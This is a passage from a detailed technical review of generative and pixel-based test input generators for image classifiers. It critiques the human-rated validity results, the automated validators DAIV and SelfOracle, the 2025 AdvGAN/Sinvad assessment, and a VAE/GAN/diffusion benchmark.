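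If raters would have confirmed only about half of the unmodified house numbers, then Feature Perturbations did almost no damage at 46 per cent, and only Sinvad's 9 per cent is clearly bad. DeepXplore complicates this reading because it changes images more heavily, yet raters confirmed 79 per cent of its images. Earlier filtering may partly explain that figure. DeepXplore had the lowest agreement rate on SVHN and lost almost a quarter of its remaining images as invalid, so the 52 left were probably the clearest.

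SVHN is thus the only dataset with a clear difference between a VAE tool and a GAN tool, and it favoured the GAN tool. The GAN may not be the reason, because the tools also used different seeds and searches.

### Two tools on the same BigGAN

On ImageNet, both tools generated their images with BigGAN, and raters accepted all 20 images from Feature Perturbations and 60 per cent of Sinvad's. The type of generator can't have caused this gap, and the 60 per cent isn't a result about VAEs, because Sinvad didn't use one in these runs. BigGAN has no encoder, so Sinvad presumably started from generated images of pizza, as Feature Perturbations did.

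Sinvad's 60 per cent validity rate is based on only ten images. The two raters disagreed about the validity of ten of its 20 images, and they accepted six of the other ten and rejected four. A 95 per cent confidence interval for six out of ten runs from about 26 to 88 per cent. The label preservation rate of 83 per cent is even less certain, because it is based on five out of six images.

Even so, the difference between the tools is unlikely to be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which Riccio and Tonella used throughout, gives a probability of about 0.008 for a split at least as uneven as 6 of 10 against 20 of 20. This calculation leaves out the ten discarded images. If all of them had been valid, Sinvad would have scored 16 of 20, and the difference would no longer be significant.

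The discarded images are also evidence, because one rater saw no real-world object in each of them. Including the four images that both raters rejected, at least one rater saw no real-world object in 14 of Sinvad's 20 images, compared with none from Feature Perturbations. Riccio and Tonella describe the failures as incoherent patches of unrelated elements.

The perfect score for Feature Perturbations is better than its developers' own results, in which some of BigGAN's images did not show the requested class even before the tool changed them. Pizza may be a class that BigGAN generates well, and choosing from a list of four answers probably helped the raters. Neither advantage was unique to Feature Perturbations, so the gap between the two tools is still unexplained.

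### Did unconstrained activations cause the gap?

Riccio and Tonella think Sinvad probably did worse because it lets the generator's activations leave the range observed during training, while Feature Perturbations keeps them inside it. They use this to explain both the lost labels on SVHN and the unrecognisable images on ImageNet.

The mechanism is plausible. As described, Sinvad's mutation adds a random number from a standard normal distribution to one element of the latent vector. BigGAN trained on vectors whose elements come from roughly that distribution, where about 0.3 per cent of values lie above 3 or below −3. For the altered element, the chance of such a value rises to about 3.4 per cent after one addition and about 18 per cent after four additions to the same element, if the search keeps additions regardless of their direction. A long search could therefore give BigGAN many values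 that it rarely or never met in training and was not designed to turn into sensible pictures.

The description of Feature Perturbations is harder to confirm, because neither paper on that tool describes clamping. The constraint may be looser than Riccio and Tonella suggest. In their 2021 paper, Dunn and colleagues did not need a penalty on large changes, because their search started with every change at zero and increased the changes so slowly that they were still acceptably small when the classifier failed.

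This slow start could by itself explain the better pizza images, without any constraint on activations. Feature Perturbations follows the classifier's gradients outward from a good image and stops at the first failure, while Sinvad may need many random changes of a fixed typical size to reach a failure.

The results for digits do not help much. On SVHN, the tools used different generators and different kinds of seed, and either difference could explain the gap in label preservation. On MNIST, the supposedly constrained tool had no advantage. Riccio and Tonella allow for this by limiting their explanation to complex images, but it then depends mainly on a single ImageNet class and ten agreed ratings of Sinvad's images. A proper test would run one tool twice from the same seeds, with and without the constraint. The 2023 study did not include such a test, so its evidence supports careful searching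 in general better than it supports any particular safeguard.

### How DAIV and SelfOracle judge an image

Having two paid raters look at every test image is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tested whether two automated validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, could do the job. Each trains a VAE on the classifier's training data, passes a new image through it, and measures how well the rebuilt image matches the original. A VAE should rebuild familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the validators reject an image when the match is poor.

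Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, introduced the method that Riccio and Tonella call DAIV, short for distribution-aware input validation. Its decoder outputs two numbers for every pixel, a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$, and the validator calculates how probable the original pixels $x_i$ are under those numbers. With normally distributed pixels, the logarithm of this probability is

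$$\log p(x) = -\sum_i \left( \frac{(x_i - \mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma_i^2) \right).$$

The score falls as a rebuilt pixel gets further from the original, and a given difference lowers it most where the decoder predicts a small standard deviation. Suppose, for example, that pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the decoder predicts a black background pixel (0) with a standard deviation of 0.05. If a tool has raised that pixel to 0.2, the first term is $0.2^2 / (2 \times 0.05^2) = 8$. Over 600 such pixels the penalty is 4,800, although a person would see only a good 5 on a slightly grey background.

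DAIV also needs a cut-off. Dola and colleagues choose a second dataset with the same image size but unrelated contents, such as FashionMNIST for a digit classifier, and score both datasets. They then pick the threshold with the highest F-measure, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. The F-measure reached 0.99 on MNIST and 0.94 on SVHN, with CIFAR-10 as the unrelated dataset for SVHN. However, testers need to separate a distorted 5 from a ruined one, which is much harder than separating digits from shirts.

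In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) designed SelfOracle to warn when a self-driving car's camera shows conditions unlike those in training. In a driving simulator, it predicted 77 per cent of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead. Its score is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original image and those of the rebuilt one.

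SelfOracle sets its threshold without a second dataset, by fitting a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors on ordinary training images. The tester chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, and the threshold is set so that only that share of the fitted curve lies above it. Riccio and Tonella chose a rate of 0.01 per cent, so only about one ordinary image in 10,000 should fail. This makes the validator very lenient, which accounts for some of the generated images it accepted.

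### A good match with people?

Riccio and Tonella measured accuracy as the share of agreed images on which the validator's verdict matched the raters'. The averages in their conference slides are 75 per cent for DAIV and 82 per cent for SelfOracle. The combined figure in the paper is 78 per cent, which they call a good match with human judgement.

That conclusion is too generous to the validators, because the raters accepted 88 per cent of the images, averaged in the same way. A program that accepted every image would therefore have agreed with the raters 88 per cent of the time, more often than either validator did.

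The individual verdicts show what went wrong. These counts add up the images from all datasets on which both raters agreed.

| Tool | Invalid to people | of these, DAIV rejected | of these, SelfOracle rejected | Valid to people | of these, DAIV rejected | of these, SelfOracle rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinvad | 11 | 0 | 0 | 169 | 2 | 0 |
| Feature Perturbations | 15 | 0 | 0 | 174 | 9 | 0 |
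| DLFuzz | 3 | 0 | 0 | 189 | 59 | 0 |
| DeepXplore | 36 | 10 | 0 | 145 | 96 | 61 |
| DeepJanus | 30 | 30 | 29 | 142 | 50 | 46 |

The human raters judged 26 images from the two generative tools invalid, and neither validator rejected any of them. DAIV rejected 11 other generated images, all of which the raters had accepted. The DLFuzz row is less certain because the published figures conflict. SelfOracle accepted either 85 of that tool's 100 MNIST images or all 99 on which the raters agreed.

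The apparent successes with DeepJanus are not much better. That tool draws black-and-white digits, which look nothing like the colour photographs in SVHN, and the validators rejected almost all of them, good and bad alike.

DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 DeepXplore MNIST images that people could read and accepted all 18 that they could not. DeepXplore's lighting effect had turned some digits almost completely white or black. A VAE trained on black backgrounds can probably rebuild a nearly black image more easily than a readable digit on a grey background.

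These errors also cast doubt on an earlier estimate by Dola and colleagues that 42 per cent of the images from three pixel-changing tools were invalid. They made the estimate with their validator, DAIV, and no people checked it. When Riccio and Tonella ran one of those tools, DLFuzz, on MNIST, DAIV rejected more than half of the images, but the raters accepted every image on which they agreed. The 42 per cent may therefore include many readable digits with a little background noise.

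### Why every ImageNet image passed

Both validators accepted all 80 ImageNet images, including the four from Sinvad and the two from DeepXplore that both raters had rejected. Riccio and Tonella attribute this to the variety of the dataset. A VAE trained on more than a million photographs has learned so many edges, textures and patches of colour that it can rebuild nearly any picture from them. Sinvad's failed pizzas were made of familiar pieces arranged senselessly. The VAE could reproduce the pieces, and neither validator checks whether together they show an object.

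DAIV also had a problem with its threshold. Riccio and Tonella followed the original advice to choose a dataset with different contents, and used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. But faces and ImageNet objects share many small visual features, so the VAE rebuilt many of the faces well too. The scores for the two datasets overlapped heavily, so no threshold could separate them.

Dola and colleagues had already warned of a related problem. A generative model can assign a higher probability to a dataset it was not trained on than to its own training dataset, as happens when a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 scores images from SVHN. They restricted their experiments to MNIST and SVHN because models trained on those datasets do not have this problem. The extension to ImageNet applied the method outside the conditions its developers had considered safe.

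### Why these validators favour generated images

On the smaller datasets, the generators and the validators learned from the same kind of data. A GAN learns to produce images that resemble its training set, and the validator passes images for that same resemblance. Riccio and Tonella therefore found it unsurprising that the images from generative models passed. A high pass rate shows that the generator learned to imitate its training data, but it gives little information about whether a particular image makes sense to a person.

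Sinvad has a further advantage on MNIST and SVHN because both the tool and the validator contain a VAE. The validator in effect tests whether a VAE trained on these digits could have produced the image, and Sinvad's images did come from such a VAE. VAE images also tend to lack fine detail, which is the hardest part for another VAE to reconstruct.

The validators and the human raters ranked the tools differently. The two validators gave Sinvad the highest or joint highest share of valid images on every dataset. The raters gave DLFuzz that position, and ranked Sinvad last on ImageNet. All 100 of Sinvad's SVHN images passed DAIV, so anyone who compared the tools with DAIV alone would have preferred them, although 91 per cent of the valid ones no longer matched their original label.

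A bias towards VAEs over GANs is harder to establish. On MNIST, DAIV accepted 97 of Sinvad's images and 90 of those from Feature Perturbations, while people accepted practically all of both. The difference is in the expected direction, but seven images in a hundred may be chance, and on SVHN the two tools were almost equal at 100 and 99. Checking the images with a different kind of model would help to separate the two effects. Dola and colleagues checked images from pixel-changing tools this way, using PixelCNN++, which calculates an image's probability directly. But a PixelCNN++ trained on the same digits would still share its training data with the generators, so it could remove only the advantage a VAE generator gets from being checked by another VAE.

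Riccio and Tonella suggest that testers generate new images with a VAE or GAN, filter them with an automated validator, and use the accepted images as seeds for a pixel-changing tool. These two validators would have accepted all 26 generated images that the raters called invalid. Riccio and Tonella also propose training validators on slightly noisy images and adding information from people about what the images mean. Training on noisy images should reduce the false rejections of readable digits, but only the information about meaning addresses the incoherent pizzas.

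## The 2025 assessment of Sinvad and AdvGAN

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, April 2025) compares Sinvad with AdvGAN, which is built on a GAN, and with DeepHunter and DeepFault, which change the pixels of real images. It reports how many failures each tool found, how natural and diverse its images were, and how long it ran. It relies on an automated score alone to judge image quality, even though DAIV and SelfOracle, the automated validators in the 2023 study, had missed every generated image that people called invalid.

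### Datasets, classifiers and budgets

Mzoughi and colleagues tested three classifiers, LeNet-5 on MNIST, VGG16 on CIFAR-10, and EfficientNetB3 on ImageNet photographs at 300 by 300 pixels. For each dataset, they took 1,000 test images that the classifier labelled correctly, divided them into ten groups of 100, and ran every tool on every group.

DeepHunter applies brightness, geometric and other changes, and favours those that raise neuron coverage. DeepFault looks for neurons whose activity correlates with the classifier's mistakes, then alters pixels to activate them. Mzoughi and colleagues describe Sinvad, like DeepHunter, as a search for neuron coverage. That doesn't match either of the searches Kang and colleagues designed, and Mzoughi and colleagues don't say which one they ran.

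Each tool ran with its default settings, with no shared limit on time, attempts or how much it could change an image. This makes the failure rates hard to compare, because a tool that is allowed to change an image more will usually fool the classifier more often. Studies of attacks on classifiers normally fix the maximum change. *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024), which extends AdvGAN, does so for this reason.

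### How AdvGAN changes an image

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, designed AdvGAN to attack classifiers. Its generator $G$ takes a real image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$, which is one number for each pixel value. The attack image is the sum of the two:

$$x' = x + G(x).$$

If a pixel has the value 0.10 and the generator outputs 0.25 for it, the new value is 0.35. Training adjusts the generator to reduce a loss with three terms:

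$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x \max(0, \lVert G(x)\rVert_2 - c).$$

The first term falls as the classifier's output moves towards a chosen wrong label. The second comes from a discriminator trained to distinguish altered images from real ones. The third penalises perturbations larger than a limit $c$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights. After training, the generator alters a new image in a single pass, without search.

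AdvGAN's generator outputs a perturbation that is added to an existing image, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of such attacks, describes. It never generates a whole digit or dog, so a tester can't use it to explore a latent space of such images. *AdvGAN++* (2019), which proposes a successor, notes that the generator has an encoder and a decoder but criticises AdvGAN for starting from the input image and not using latent features.

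Mzoughi and colleagues class AdvGAN with Sinvad as a tool that synthesises entirely new inputs, but AdvGAN works like pixel-changing tools such as DLFuzz. AdvGAN and DLFuzz both add noise to real images, though AdvGAN learns its noise and DLFuzz computes it afresh. The study therefore compares a search of a VAE's latent space with learned pixel noise, and its results can't show whether a VAE or a GAN generates better test images. Mode collapse, for example, could not have reduced the variety of AdvGAN's digits, because they all came from the test set.

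AdvGAN's success depends only slightly on its discriminator, the part that makes it a GAN. When Xiao and colleagues removed the discriminator's term from the loss and retrained on MNIST with the same limit on pixel changes, the attack succeeded 91.1 per cent of the time, compared with 98.3 per cent for the full version.

AdvGAN also finds a different kind of fault from Feature Perturbations, the GAN tool in the 2023 study. Xiao and colleagues tried AdvGAN's MNIST images on classifiers trained to withstand pixel attacks, and only 6 to 19 per cent still caused the intended error. Dunn and colleagues found that classifiers with similar training did badly on images from Feature Perturbations. The datasets differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but testers who chose AdvGAN as their GAN tool would probably miss many of the faults that changes to larger features expose.

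### Measures and scores

Mzoughi and colleagues used two failure rates. The defect detection rate (DDR) is the share of seeds from which a tool produced at least one misclassified image, and is the closest thing in the study to failure yield. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of all generated images that the classifier got wrong:

$$\text{DDR} = \frac{\text{seeds with a misclassified image}}{\text{all seeds}}, \qquad \text{ASR} = \frac{\text{misclassified images}}{\text{all generated images}}.$$

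The share of seeds that lead to a failure can differ widely from the share of generated images that fail. On CIFAR-10, DeepHunter found a failure for 72 per cent of the seeds, although only 6 per cent of its images failed, because it makes many attempts per seed.

For naturalness they used Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), a distance between the seed and the altered image, with lower values counting as more natural. For diversity they used the perturbation magnitude,

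$$\text{PM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i^{\text{orig}} - x_i^{\text{trans}} \rVert_2,$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels and the two terms are a pixel's values before and after the change. They reported its average and its standard deviation over all images, and treated the standard deviation as the measure of diversity. Running time is the total processing time divided by the number of images, from a separate run on ten seeds.

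| Measure | Sinvad, MNIST | AdvGAN, MNIST | Sinvad, CIFAR-10 | AdvGAN, CIFAR-10 | Sinvad, ImageNet | AdvGAN, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR | 89.0% | 99.1% | 52.3% | 83.8% | 100% | 32.0% |
| ASR | 89.0% | 99.1% | 80.2% | 83.8% | 100% | 32.0% |
| LPIPS | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| PM, average | 9.41 | 3.83 | 28.75 | 5.34 | infinite | 1.28 |
| PM, standard deviation | 1.45 | 0.52 | 4.93 | 0.72 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
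| Seconds per image | 57.6 | 15.6 | 87.0 | 25.2 | 540 | 60 |

On CIFAR-10, Sinvad's ASR of 80.2 per cent is higher than its DDR of 52.3 failures per hundred seeds. This can't happen if a tool makes the same number of images from every seed, and the two rates are equal if it makes one image per seed. Mzoughi and colleagues suggest that Sinvad concentrates on adversarial examples rather than defects, but both rates count the same event. Sinvad may have returned no image for some seeds. If it returned at most one image per seed, the rates imply about 65 images per hundred seeds.

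Neither rate accounts for whether an image is valid or has kept its label. In the 2023 study, only 58 per cent of Sinvad's MNIST images still showed the original digit. If that share held here, about 52 of Sinvad's 89 failures per hundred MNIST seeds would be true misclassifications. AdvGAN would probably lose far fewer failures this way, since DLFuzz, which also adds noise to real digits, kept the label on 99 per cent of its MNIST images. The true gap between the tools may therefore be much wider than ten points, but it would reflect the advantage of small pixel changes on this measure and would not show how well GANs generate images.

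### Sinvad's perfect score on ImageNet

Sinvad's failure rate on ImageNet is the highest in the study, but the tool did not work on that dataset. Mzoughi and colleagues could not adapt its VAE to photographs of this size, and report that it produced invalid images, some completely black.

A generator can easily reach a 100 per cent failure rate by producing black images. The classifier gives every black image the same label, and with 1,000 classes that label will almost always differ from the seed's label, which counts as a failure.

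The infinite perturbation magnitude suggests a numerical error. A black picture differs from a photograph by a finite amount, so the VAE, or the program that measured its output, must have produced non-finite values. Image software can turn such values into black pixels. The standard deviation of 0.0 can't be a real measurement either, because infinite values have no standard deviation.

These results come from one small VAE applied to images much larger than those it was built for. Earlier ImageNet experiments with Sinvad used either BigGAN or a much deeper VAE. Mzoughi and colleagues recommend a vector-quantised VAE, which builds images from a learned list of codes, but did not test one.

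### Does a low LPIPS mean a natural image?

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced LPIPS. The program runs both images through a network trained for another task, in this case AlexNet, an image classifier. It then compares the activations inside the network, position by position:

$$d(x, x_0) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \lVert w_l \odot (\hat{y}^l_{hw} - \hat{y}^l_{0hw}) \rVert_2^2.$$

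Here $\hat{y}^l_{hw}$ and $\hat{y}^l_{0hw}$ are the two images' scaled activations in layer $l$ at position $(h, w)$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width, and the weights $w_l$ set how much each type of feature counts.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgements. People saw a small piece of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and chose the one closer to the original. Even before this fitting, distances computed with AlexNet agreed with people's choices 68.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.2 per cent for plain pixel distance. People agreed with one another 73.9 per cent of the time.

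LPIPS is a reasonable measure of how similar two pictures look, but not of how natural they look. Zhang and colleagues state that their data concern similarity rather than quality. An unchanged seed scores a perfect 0, and a flawless 9 in someone else's handwriting scores worse because it looks different from the seed. LPIPS therefore penalises a latent-space search for the larger changes it is meant to make, and favours a tool like AdvGAN that leaves most of the original picture in place.

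Sinvad is probably at a further disadvantage because its VAE blurs the seed, and Zhang and colleagues found that distances of this kind are especially sensitive to blur. Mzoughi and colleagues could have measured this effect by scoring seeds that the VAE had encoded and decoded without a search, but they report no such scores.

An image that has changed class can still score well, because a few darkened pixels may turn a 9 into a 4 and the formula doesn't account for which digit the picture shows. Zhang and colleagues chose pieces of only 64 by 64 pixels so that people would focus on low-level detail and less on what the picture depicted. The MNIST scores illustrate the risk, since Sinvad's 0.29 is better than DeepHunter's 0.45 even though Sinvad is known to turn one digit into another.

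Mzoughi and colleagues did not ask people to look at the images. They call LPIPS a proxy for naturalness and acknowledge that other measures might contradict it. They note that other researchers have used human ratings, but consider this impractical for large numbers of images.

Xiao and colleagues ran a small human study of AdvGAN. Fifty paid workers saw pairs of ImageNet-sized photographs for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. They picked the altered photograph 49.4 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.01 in this study, compared with 0.3 for MNIST, so the result is little evidence of how realistic AdvGAN's digits look. The workers also did not name the object in each photograph, although such a small change could hardly have made it look like a different object.

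### Diversity and running time

Sinvad had the highest standard deviation of perturbation magnitude on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Mzoughi and colleagues conclude that it was the most diverse tool on both. However, their measure captures only how much the changes vary in size. A tool could score well by adding the same grey haze to every digit in varying amounts, while one that redrew each digit in a different style would score zero if all the changes were the same size.

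Tools that make bigger changes also tend to have bigger standard deviations. Dividing each standard deviation by its average removes most of Sinvad's lead over AdvGAN. Sinvad's result is then 15 per cent on MNIST and 17 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 14 and 13 per cent for AdvGAN. DeepHunter's is much higher, at 26 and 40 per cent. The study does not report whether either tool's failures exposed different weaknesses in the classifier.

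AdvGAN was faster than Sinvad on every dataset, but the times per image depend heavily on the decision to use only ten seeds. Mzoughi and colleagues attribute AdvGAN's speed to generating images in a single pass. Xiao and colleagues measured less than 0.01 seconds for 1,000 images generated this way, whereas Mzoughi and colleagues report 15.6 seconds per image on MNIST. Most of that is presumably training time divided among the ten images. If so, the same 156 seconds spread over 1,000 images would be about 0.16 seconds each. Sinvad's time per image would also fall, since Mzoughi and colleagues attribute much of it to training the VAE, but Sinvad would still have to run a new search for every seed.

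### Does the ranking depend on complexity?

AdvGAN had the highest DDR on MNIST, and DeepFault had the lowest, with failures from 1 per cent of the seeds. On CIFAR-10, DeepFault had the highest DDR, at 90 per cent, and Sinvad had the lowest. On ImageNet, leaving out Sinvad's broken images, DeepFault had the highest DDR, at 43 per cent, followed by DeepHunter at 34 per cent and AdvGAN at 32 per cent.

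Mzoughi and colleagues conclude that the tools do worse as datasets become more complex. The three tools that worked did clearly worse on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but between MNIST and CIFAR-10, DeepHunter barely changed and DeepFault improved greatly. In the master's thesis *Building Robust Deep Learning Models for Visual Perception Tasks*, which contains the same study, Mzoughi (2025) credits DeepFault with more consistent performance across tasks, which is hard to reconcile with its rates of 1, 90 and 43 per cent.

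Both the classifier and the amount by which the tools altered the images differed between the datasets. DeepFault's average perturbation was 0.13 on MNIST and 7.85 on CIFAR-10. The pixel scales may differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that DeepFault's default settings barely changed the MNIST digits. The same method might have ranked higher on MNIST if it had been allowed to make larger changes.

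Maryam and colleagues also found that the best generator depends on the dataset. Their evidence is stronger because they had people check whether the generated test inputs were valid and kept their labels.

AdvGAN fell to 32 per cent on ImageNet, but Xiao and colleagues reported success on all 100 of their ImageNet-type photographs, at almost the same resolution, against a different classifier, Inception v3. The lower figure is therefore not a fixed limit of the method. Mzoughi and colleagues had to enlarge the generator for EfficientNetB3, and the gap could come from that change, from the training or from the classifier itself.

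## The 2025 benchmark of VAEs, GANs and diffusion models: design, failures found and cost

None of the earlier studies used a VAE and a GAN in the same search program, so they could not show how much of a tool's result came from its generator. Maryam and colleagues wrote one search program and ran it with each generator in turn. They presented the benchmark in 2025 at the IEEE Conference on Software Testing, Verification and Validation.

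The benchmark has five tasks: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet classes, teddy bear and pizza. Each task has a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model, for a total of 15 test input generators. Each generator ran with a low and a high perturbation step. Within a task, all three generators tested the same classifier. The classifiers' reported accuracy is 99.5 per cent on MNIST, 95.2 on SVHN, 86.4 on CIFAR-10 and 75 on ImageNet.

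### One search for every generator

The search is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, discards the worst and breeds new ones from the rest. For each seed, the program takes these steps:

1. Draw the seed's image and give up if the classifier mislabels it.
2. Make 25 mutated copies of the seed's latent vector.
3. Draw an image from each of the 25 vectors and calculate its fitness, the expected class's lead over its nearest rival.
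4. If the lowest fitness is below zero, return that image as a failure and stop.
5. Otherwise, keep the ten vectors with the lowest fitness.
6. Double the perturbation step if the best fitness is the same as in the previous round. If it has changed, reset the step to its initial size.
7. Breed 15 new vectors from the ten survivors and return to step 3, for at most 250 rounds.

Breeding starts with crossover. The program picks two survivors at random, cuts both vectors at the same random point, and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. It then mutates the result and clamps it. A search that uses its whole budget generates 25 × 250 = 6,250 images, and each seed can produce at most one failure.

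Unlike Sinvad's genetic algorithm, the benchmark's search rewards any loss of confidence and ignores distance from the seed. It stops at the first failure, so its images usually lie just past the point where the label changes, but only the size and number of mutations limit how far they are from the seed. The benchmark's VAE results therefore apply to a VAE used with this particular search, and Sinvad could do better or worse.

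To set the perturbation steps, Maryam and colleagues generated 1,000 seeds with each model and measured the range between the lowest and highest latent values. They divided this range by 10,000 for the low step and by 1,000 for the high step. For a GAN with 100 latent numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, the 1,000 seeds would contain 100,000 values, with extremes typically near −4.4 and 4.4. The steps would then be about 0.0009 and 0.009, so even the high step would change each number by about a hundredth of its standard deviation.

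Maryam and colleagues write that preliminary experiments showed clamping was essential for validity, but they give no figures. With steps this small, clamping should rarely have had any effect. A latent number that starts at 1 would need nearly 400 typical high-step mutations, all in the same direction, to reach 4.4, and the search allows only 250 rounds. Clamping could matter if the step doubled several times in a row, or if the preliminary experiments used larger steps. All the published runs used clamping, so they do not test Riccio and Tonella's idea that such limits prevent unrecognisable images.

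### One round with numbers

The following invented example goes through a full round with a smaller population. The population has five vectors of four numbers each, and two of the vectors survive, the same proportion as ten out of 25. The seed is (0.50, −1.20, 0.30, 2.00), its image shows a 9, and its fitness is 0.80. The perturbation step is 0.10, far larger than in the benchmark, to make the changes visible. During training, the latent values stayed between −2.10 and 2.10.

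| Candidate | Vector | Score for "9" | Highest other score | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.58, −1.25, 0.22, 2.04) | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| B | (0.41, −1.12, 0.36, 1.91) | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| C | (0.47, −1.31, 0.15, 2.08) | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| D | (0.55, −1.08, 0.33, 1.97) | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| E | (0.62, −1.19, 0.41, 2.02) | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.79 |

The best fitness is 0.69, so the classifier still labels every image a 9. This score improves on the seed's 0.80, and the step stays at 0.10. Candidates A and C survive, and the program has to breed three new vectors.

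For the first new vector, it cuts the parents after the second number and joins the start of A to the end of C, which gives (0.58, −1.25, 0.15, 2.08). The mutation then draws the noise (−0.40, −0.90, −1.10, 0.50), multiplies it by 0.10 and adds it to the vector, giving (0.54, −1.34, 0.04, 2.13). The last number is above the limit, so clamping reduces it to 2.10.

Candidate C stays in the population unchanged, so the best fitness in the next round can't be worse than 0.69 if the generator always produces the same image from the same vector. If no new candidate beats 0.69, the step doubles to 0.20, then to 0.40 after another round without improvement. Any improvement resets it to 0.10.

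### How many seeds were usable

Maryam and colleagues gave each generator 100 attempts per task to produce a seed. The table shows how many seeds the classifier labelled correctly, how many of those led to a failure, and the average number of search rounds. A search that found no failure counts as 250 rounds.

| Task | Generator | Usable seeds | Failures, low step | Failures, high step | Rounds, low step | Rounds, high step |
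|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 99 | 4 | 99 | 245.4 | 62.9 |
| | GAN | 99 | 8 | 96 | 242.1 | 107.5 |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 44 | 87 | 164.6 | 26.8 |
| SVHN | VAE | 66 | 33 | 66 | 178.2 | 27.0 |
| | GAN | 84 | 36 | 83 | 182.2 | 39.0 |
| | Diffusion | 95 | 66 | 95 | 131.0 | 13.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 32 | 39 | 118.9 | 19.5 |
| | GAN | 69 | 46 | 69 | 140.3 | 25.8 |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 78 | 87 | 85.6 | 14.2 |
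| Teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 14 | 14 | 13.6 | 1.4 |
| | GAN | 85 | 85 | 85 | 98.3 | 26.4 |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 86 | 87 | 48.5 | 6.6 |
| Pizza | VAE | 25 | 25 | 25 | 13.0 | 2.6 |
| | GAN | 99 | 87 | 99 | 172.9 | 47.9 |
| | Diffusion | 73 | 71 | 73 | 83.6 | 12.5 |

The VAE had 99 usable seeds on MNIST but only 14 for teddy bears. Its seeds are real test images that it has encoded and decoded, so most of the unusable seeds result from poor copying. The CIFAR-10 classifier has a reported accuracy of 86 per cent, but it correctly classified only 39 of the 100 copies. Kang and colleagues saw a similar loss when they passed small ImageNet pictures through a simple VAE.

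The diffusion model's counts, 95 on SVHN and 87 on CIFAR-10, nearly match the classifiers' reported accuracy, so they are about as high as one would expect from realistic images. The model did worse on MNIST, and Maryam and colleagues suggest that it struggled with greyscale digits after learning from colour pictures.

The GAN's 99 usable pizza seeds are harder to interpret, because the classifier's average accuracy on ImageNet is only 75 per cent and it recognised 73 of the diffusion model's pizzas. The GAN may draw very typical pizzas, which are easy to classify. That would also explain why its searches took almost four times as many rounds as the diffusion model's, since a typical pizza is probably further from any other class. A high seed count can therefore reflect low variety as well as good images.

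### Why the low step separates the generators

At the high step, 1,104 of the 1,108 usable seeds led to a failure, so the number of failures depends almost entirely on the number of usable seeds. Over all five tasks, the GANs produced 432 failures, the diffusion models 429 and the VAEs 243. The four seeds that didn't lead to a failure all came from GANs, according to the paper's results table, although its text attributes the lowest failure rate, 96.97 per cent on MNIST, to the VAE instead of the GAN.

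With the same seeds at the low step, the diffusion models produced 345 failures, the GANs 262 and the VAEs 108. The widest gap was on MNIST, where the diffusion model produced 44 failures, the GAN eight and the VAE four.

A simple model of the search explains most of this. Suppose the search has to travel a distance $D$ through the latent space to reach a failure, and each round takes it forward by $c$ times the perturbation step $\delta$. The number of rounds is then

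$$n \approx \frac{D}{c\,\delta}.$$

The high step is ten times the low step, so a search that takes 27 rounds at the high step should take about 270 at the low step, slightly more than the budget allows.

The results on the three datasets of small images fit this prediction well. The CIFAR-10 VAE averaged just under 20 rounds at the high step, for a prediction of 195 at the low step, where it found failures for 82 per cent of its seeds. The MNIST diffusion model and the SVHN VAE both averaged about 27 rounds at the high step, and each found failures for about half of its seeds at the low step. The MNIST VAE and GAN averaged 63 and 107 rounds at the high step, for predictions of roughly 630 and 1,070 at the low step, where they found almost no failures.

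The rule works less well for the ImageNet GAN, which took less than four times as many rounds at the low step as at the high step. Doubling the step may have helped it. In principle, doubling should speed up any slow search, because four rounds without progress make the low step 16 times larger, which is more than the high step. On MNIST, this evidently happened too rarely to help, probably because in most rounds at least one of the 15 new candidates was slightly better, and each small gain reset the step.

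The low-step counts therefore mainly measure speed under a fixed limit. At the high step, the VAE and the GAN found failures for 195 of their 198 usable seeds, so the diffusion model's lead on MNIST does not mean that it can reach failures the others can't. With a limit of 2,500 rounds, much of the gap at the low step might disappear.

Maryam and colleagues also observe that the low-step searches succeeded more often on the more complex datasets, and attribute this to harder tasks and less accurate classifiers. This is plausible, because a less accurate classifier probably leaves more images close to a wrong label. But the generators also changed between datasets, so the two causes can't be separated using the failure rates.

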